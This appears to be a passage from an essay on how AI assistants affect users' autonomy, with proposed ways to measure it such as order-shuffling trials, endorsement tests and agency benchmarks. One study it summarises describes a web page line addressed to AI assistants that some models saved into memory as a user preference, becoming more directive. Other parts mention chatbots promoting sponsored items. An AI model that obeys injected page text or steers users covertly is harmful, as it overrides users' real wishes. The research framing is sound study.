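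AI voting advice also raises a serious problem of unchecked power, because one model can push many voters in the same direction. Relatively few people may ask for such advice. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) puts the share who were likely to use AI for political advice at 8.4% among people aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% among those 55 and older. But if 8% of voters ask a chatbot, 40% of those follow its advice, and 20% of the followers are wrongly sent to one of the two parties, about 0.6% of all votes would be affected, or roughly one seat in the 150-seat Dutch parliament.

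Voting tools aren't neutral either. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues showed in 2009 that the choice of statements affects which parties a tool recommends. But StemWijzer shows every voter the same statements, and voters can look up each party's answers to see why a party ranked first. They can't check a chatbot's recommendation in a comparable way.

The authority's van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons, according to Euronews (2025). Refusing would prevent these errors, but it would also turn away people who are entitled to ask for help. Some voters have always followed a newspaper's endorsement or a well-informed friend, and the argument for choosing not to choose applies to them too. The better objection to chatbots is that their advice was wrong. Until they pass a test of accuracy, they could explain what each party proposes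 on the issues a voter raises, and refer anyone who wants a ranking to a tool that shows how it calculates one.

All four companies have since released newer models, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the problem may remain. Beeble's company blog post *The Blind Spot in the Booth* describes a later test by the authority, before the 2026 municipal elections, in which chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude often ignored local parties.

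### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, including facilitating human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also removes most of the detailed style rules so that the form of an answer can adapt to each person's preferences.

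OpenAI's Model Spec treats reflection in a way close to Frankfurt and Dworkin. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides what people "really" want risks paternalism.

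This principle is easy to apply to an email but harder to apply to a shortlist. If the traveller asks about the hotel with the rooftop bar, the model can mention the noise and let them decide. But when it cuts forty hotels to three, it acts on predictions about the other thirty-seven that the traveller has no chance to dispute. The model can respect the principle by saying what it filtered out and offering to bring it back. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give the model little help with difficult cases like this one.

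OpenAI also gives its own power as a reason for restraint. It writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its own view of what is good for society determined which instructions its models obeyed, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A hotel chain that builds an app on the model therefore has considerable say over what the traveller sees.

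*Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Anthropic's Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to influence them with evidence and sound arguments rather than techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It accepts people relying on Claude when they would endorse doing so on reflection, which covers a traveller who just wants one hotel. It also says Claude may be manipulating someone if it influences them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to learn about. Leaving a hotel off a shortlist because it pays no commission would fail that test.

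Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Even a model that followed them perfectly could be fair only to the hotels it has information about. If a booking site removes the Adler before the list reaches the model, the traveller will never hear of it, even if the model ranks the remaining hotels honestly, explains its criteria and offers to show more.

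## How can an effect on autonomy be measured?

Researchers can measure how free people feel, how easily a shortlist changes their choices, whether they stand by those choices, and how often an assistant decides for them. The same shortlist can do well on one measure and badly on another. No single measure can show whether a shortlist has reduced someone's autonomy, partly because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is.

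### Asking people how free they felt

The easiest method is a questionnaire. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." The other was that the available actions were so restrictive "that I can hardly make my own decisions", and the researchers reversed its score. *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on refining robots' task plans, used five statements, including "The system let me do things my own way" and "The system let me be in control of what I did."

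A study of this kind needs a comparison group and a few minutes of each person's time. Faas and colleagues calculated that 271 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their four groups.

Asking people about restriction only works if they can see the restriction. The actions that the drone's AI ruled out stayed on the screen in grey. But a traveller shown five of forty hotels doesn't see the other thirty-five, and may sincerely report having had a free choice.

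People also often don't know what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

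*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this experiment doesn't discredit introspection about decisions, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. Even if that is right, the questionnaire is still an unreliable measure of steering, because steering is a cause. A traveller can accurately report weighing price against quiet without knowing that the first hotel got most of their attention.

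Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. In the Kindle experiment by Salvi and colleagues, every chat group was more satisfied than the search group, including those whose chatbot promoted sponsored books. A high autonomy score is therefore only weak reassurance about a shortlist, though a low score is still a reason to worry.

### Shuffling the order

Researchers can measure *order dependence* without asking people for their reasons. They take three equally suitable hotels, shuffle their order for each traveller, and count how often people choose the hotel listed first. If order doesn't matter, the first hotel should get a third of the choices. If it gets 50%, the excess is about 16.7 percentage points.

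We would see that result if a quarter of travellers took the first hotel automatically and the rest ignored the order. The first hotel would get 25% from the first group and a third of the remaining 75%, which is another 25%.

The number of travellers needed depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a third to 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The formula is

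*n* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

where *p*₀ is the share expected by chance and *p*₁ is the share to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₀ = 1/3 and *p*₁ = 0.40, this gives

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.471 + 0.84 × 0.490) / 0.0667)² ≈ 20² = 400.

Detecting an excess half as large would take about 1,600 travellers. Comparing two versions of an assistant also takes more people, because chance affects both results. Researchers need about 820 travellers for each version to distinguish one where 33% choose the first hotel from one where 40% do.

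If one of the three hotels is clearly better, the shuffle still puts it first a third of the time, so the first-listed hotel would still get a third of the picks if order had no effect. But most travellers will pick the better hotel wherever it is listed, so the excess over a third will be small. Order can matter most when the hotels are equally good, so a test with such hotels exaggerates the effect of order on lists that have an obvious winner.

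A large excess can be harmless, since a traveller who takes the first of three equally good hotels loses nothing and saves time. The excess can also be small even when the assistant is steering people, because praising one hotel lavishly wherever it appears may create no order dependence. Researchers can detect this kind of steering by choosing at random which hotel the assistant praises and counting how often people take it.

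### Telling people how the list was made

*Reflective endorsement* means people stand by their choice after learning how the assistant made the list. This measure is close to Dworkin's idea of autonomy. Measuring it requires an honest explanation of the list, a real chance to switch, and a record of both choices. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, some who had kept their book gave it up.

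People may switch or stay for reasons unrelated to whether the hotel suits them. Some will reject a good hotel because they resent being steered, and others will keep a poor one because they have already settled on it. People even defend choices they didn't make. In experiments on *choice blindness*, volunteers choose between photos of two faces, and the researchers secretly swap the photos before asking for reasons. Many volunteers then explain why they preferred the face they had turned down.

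Researchers can separate endorsement from inertia by telling some travellers before they choose that the hotels are listed in random order, and telling others afterwards. Suppose 50% of the second group take the first hotel, and 48% still want it after being told. If only 35% of those told beforehand take the first hotel, the second group's continued preference for it is mostly inertia. If 49% of them take it, people apparently don't mind letting the order determine their choice.

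People can also endorse a result without endorsing how it came about. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that shows people which decisions an AI made while working with them. Several users were surprised by how much the AI had decided without their instruction. One agreed with the final result but recognised that they hadn't made the small decisions behind it. Researchers should therefore ask travellers whether they still want the hotel and whether they accept how the assistant narrowed the list.

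### Comparing the shortlist with the full set

A *counterfactual match* occurs when someone chooses the same hotel from a shortlist as they would have chosen from all forty. Researchers can randomly assign travellers to one list or the other and compare how often each group picks each hotel. This is safer than showing the same traveller both lists, because the first choice would influence the second.

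Even a fair shortlist can have a low match. If only 30% of the people who see all forty hotels choose one of the three on the shortlist, at least 70% of travellers can't get their first choice from it. Comparing shortlists of the same length is more useful, because it shows which one leaves out fewer of the hotels people want.

Group totals can also hide changes that cancel out. If the shortlist moves ten travellers from the Adler to the Zentral and ten others in the opposite direction, the totals stay the same. A mismatch may also be harmless, because a traveller who likes the Adler and the Linde equally might pick either. Researchers should therefore ask how much people would pay to swap as well.

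This measure needs the most expensive data. Reading about all forty hotels takes 80 minutes at two minutes each, and people who skim may choose badly. The order of the long list may also affect what they choose. The researchers would have to shuffle the list, provide filters and pay people for their time.

### Who asks for more?

*Exit* is how often people ask for more options or choose something outside the list. An assistant's logs record requests for more options, but not what people do after they leave. In Iannelli and Ai's browsing data, for instance, shoppers often reached a recommended shop through a web search instead of the assistant's link.

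The exit rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 5% of travellers ask for more hotels, the list may be excellent, the button may be hard to find, or people may not suspect that anything is missing. A more informative measure is whether the exit rate rises when the list gets worse. If 10% ask for more when the hotels match their needs well and 30% do when the match is poor, many travellers can tell the difference. If the figures are 10% and 11%, being able to ask for more gives travellers little protection.

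The rate at which people accept an assistant's pick is also ambiguous. A traveller who books the assistant's pick nine times out of ten may have judged each one carefully or not at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It argues that neither trust ratings nor agreement with the AI can show whether they do.

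Researchers can't mark a traveller's taste as right or wrong, but they can include a factual mistake, such as recommending a €200 hotel to someone whose limit is €150, and count how many people notice. They can also ask travellers to name a favourite before seeing the assistant's recommendation, to measure how often it changes their minds.

### Do people's choices become more alike?

Some effects only show up over many choices. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied how variety changes when AI agents choose for people. It measured *distinctiveness*, how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, and *diversity*, how varied one person's choices are.

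The first study used records of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages the user followed and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personalised agent the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's status updates. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random. Since the user had chosen to follow both pages, the random picks were a fair sample of the user's interests.

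In the second study, 348 people each picked at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from catalogues of 150, making 12,097 choices in total. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then picked the same number of items. The personalised agent had a summary of what the person had written to ChatGPT.

A page or film counted as distinctive if few people followed or knew it. *Topical diversity* was 0 if all of a person's choices fell into one category and 1 if they were spread evenly over the categories. *Psychological diversity* was based on the personalities of each page's followers in the first study, and on a numerical comparison of the items in the second. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the comparison, in standard deviations.

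| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: topical diversity | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

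The paper's results are more mixed than its subtitle, which says that AI agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity. In the first study, the personalised agent reduced both. In the second, the generic agent made people's choices much more mainstream but also more varied, while the personalised agent made them more unusual but less varied on one measure.

Someone who stays with one hotel chain in every city may be choosing exactly as they wish, so variety isn't the same as autonomy. An agent can misrepresent a person as badly by adding variety as by removing it. Matz and colleagues therefore also checked whether people with unusual or varied tastes got unusual or varied choices from their agents. Most personalised agents showed little sign of this. The exceptions were agents that could see what the person had already chosen from the same catalogue, especially when the agents picked everything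 at once.

Agents that picked one item at a time reduced variety more than those that picked a whole batch. This could matter for travel, because people usually book one trip at a time. An assistant that sensibly suggests a small, quiet hotel for each trip may never suggest anything else.

These results are about delegation. When people chose for themselves, their choices were almost equally varied whether the catalogue was in random order or sorted by ChatGPT. A shortlist might have more effect than sorting, since it also removes options, but the study didn't include one. To measure loss of variety, researchers need many choices from each person and a record of what that person chooses without the assistant.

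### Does the assistant decide for the user?

Researchers can also test the assistant without recruiting users. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured how often answers are *directive*, meaning that they pick an option without laying out the trade-off. The test uses 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. An answer counts as directive only if two AI judges agree that it is.

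Five models answered each question twice, with notes about the user in their memory. When the notes contained only facts about the user's situation, 0% to 3% of answers were directive. Cahyono then added a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". In another version, the models first summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, then wrote their own notes. Some saved that line as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings.

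| Model | Directive answers, user prefers short answers | Directive answers, after the web page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

A user asked Gemini whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. Gemini told them to take the train, partly to reduce their carbon footprint, which the user hadn't said they cared about. Similarly, if a traveller once asked for shorter recipes, an assistant might later tell them only to book the Adler, without mentioning the steep walk.

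Each figure in the table comes from 40 answers, so differences of a few points mean little. The test also can't show whether users follow the advice. A directive answer may be what the user wants, although that defence doesn't apply when the preference came from a web page.

It would help to report directive answers separately for people who asked the assistant to decide. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) offers a way to sort the requests, which it applies to 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people. It distinguishes prompts that treat an AI as the decision-maker from those that ask it for a way to decide or for other perspectives. "Which hotel should I book?" belongs to the first kind, and "How should I weigh quiet against location?" to the second.

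*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that may support people's agency, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. An AI evaluator scored each response by starting at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

One behaviour was asking a clarifying question when a request lacked crucial information. The average score was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored under 10%, but the newest ones at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Another behaviour was leaving important life decisions to the user. The average score was 39.2%, with xAI's models lowest at 17.8% and Anthropic's highest at 59.5%. Models typically hesitated to decide but still ended by recommending something.

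Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest, at 25.1%, on respecting unusual values. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model lost points for steering the user back towards money. An average over all six behaviours would hide this weakness.

A high score can conflict with what a user wants, because a model earns points for not making a decision that the user has explicitly asked it to make. This also conflicts with Sunstein's defence of choosing to let others decide. People disagree about which answers support agency. When 468 people rated some of the answers, an individual's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI evaluator's ratings agreed more closely with the human average (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a ranking or a target.

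### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real use by having AI models assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

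The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who regularly asks "what should I do" and accepts the answer may or may not end up acting against their values. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type.

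Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their autonomy than to other conversations. But ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often including expressions of regret. A study of hotel choices should therefore ask people about their choice again after the trip.

This method would probably miss most problems with shortlists. On its scale, help with low-stakes tasks, which would include most hotel bookings, counts as having no potential to distort actions. A transcript also doesn't show which hotels the assistant left out. The researchers couldn't detect regret that someone never mentioned, and because they analysed each conversation separately, they also couldn't detect regret expressed only in a later chat.

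### A trial of number, order and recommendation

One trial could combine most of these measures. Researchers would recruit people planning a trip to an unfamiliar city, ask what matters to them, and identify the ten of the forty suitable hotels that match their answers best and the ten that match worst. They would then randomly assign each traveller to one of seven groups.

| Group | What travellers see |
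|---|---|
| A | Three of the ten best matches |
| B | The same, with one hotel marked as the assistant's pick |
| C | Six of the ten best matches |
| D | The same, with one hotel marked |
| E | Like B, but the assistant says first that the order and the mark are random |
| F | Three of the ten worst matches |
| G | All forty hotels, with filters and plenty of time |

The assistant would shuffle every list, choose at random which hotel to mark as its pick, and describe all the hotels even-handedly. The marked hotel would be equally likely to appear in any position, so the researchers could separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the order. The trial would also measure the effect of marking a hotel without arguing for it, which the Kindle experiment didn't test.

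With 820 travellers in each group, or 5,740 in total, the trial could detect a difference between any two groups if the rate was 33% in one and 40% in the other. To compare lists of different lengths, the researchers could estimate the share of travellers who take the first hotel automatically. If *s* is the share who choose the first hotel and *k* is the number of hotels, the estimate is (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). For example, the estimate is 25% if 50% of travellers choose the first of three hotels, or if 37.5% choose the first of six.

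Every list except the full one would have a button for seeing more hotels. After choosing, travellers would rate how free they felt and say what had influenced them. The researchers would then explain how the assistant had made the list, show all forty hotels and let everyone change their choice.

The accounts of autonomy disagree about which results would count as erosion.

| Account of autonomy | Result that would count as erosion |
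|---|---|
| Enough options (Raz) | Travellers in A often switch to a kind of hotel that their list lacked, and those in C seldom do |
| Choosing by standards you endorse (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Travellers in B take the first or marked hotel much more often than those in E, who know that the order and mark are random |
| Freedom from unchecked power (Pettit) | Travellers in F, whose hotels match poorly, ask for more no more often than those in A |
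| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | The first or marked hotel gets extra choices, and the people who took it deny that its place or mark mattered |

The last result would show that the influence was hidden, but on this account manipulation must also be intentional. To establish intent, researchers would need to know why a company had designed its lists that way. A low autonomy rating wouldn't count as erosion on any of the four accounts, but it would still be a reason to change the list.

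The same results could support opposite conclusions about autonomy. Suppose half the travellers in both B and E take the first hotel. Knowing that the order is random doesn't change what they do, so they seem content to let it decide, and their choices pass the test of endorsed standards. But suppose also that 10% of those in A and 11% of those in F ask for more. Then travellers can't tell a good list from a poor one, so whoever controls the list has power over them that they can't check.

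A single booking can't show whether an assistant gradually changes what people care about. To test that, the researchers would have to follow travellers with and without the assistant over several trips, and ask them before each trip how much price, quiet and location matter to them. If the travellers who used an assistant that never mentions noise stopped caring about quiet while the others didn't, the assistant would have changed the standards that the test of endorsement relies on.
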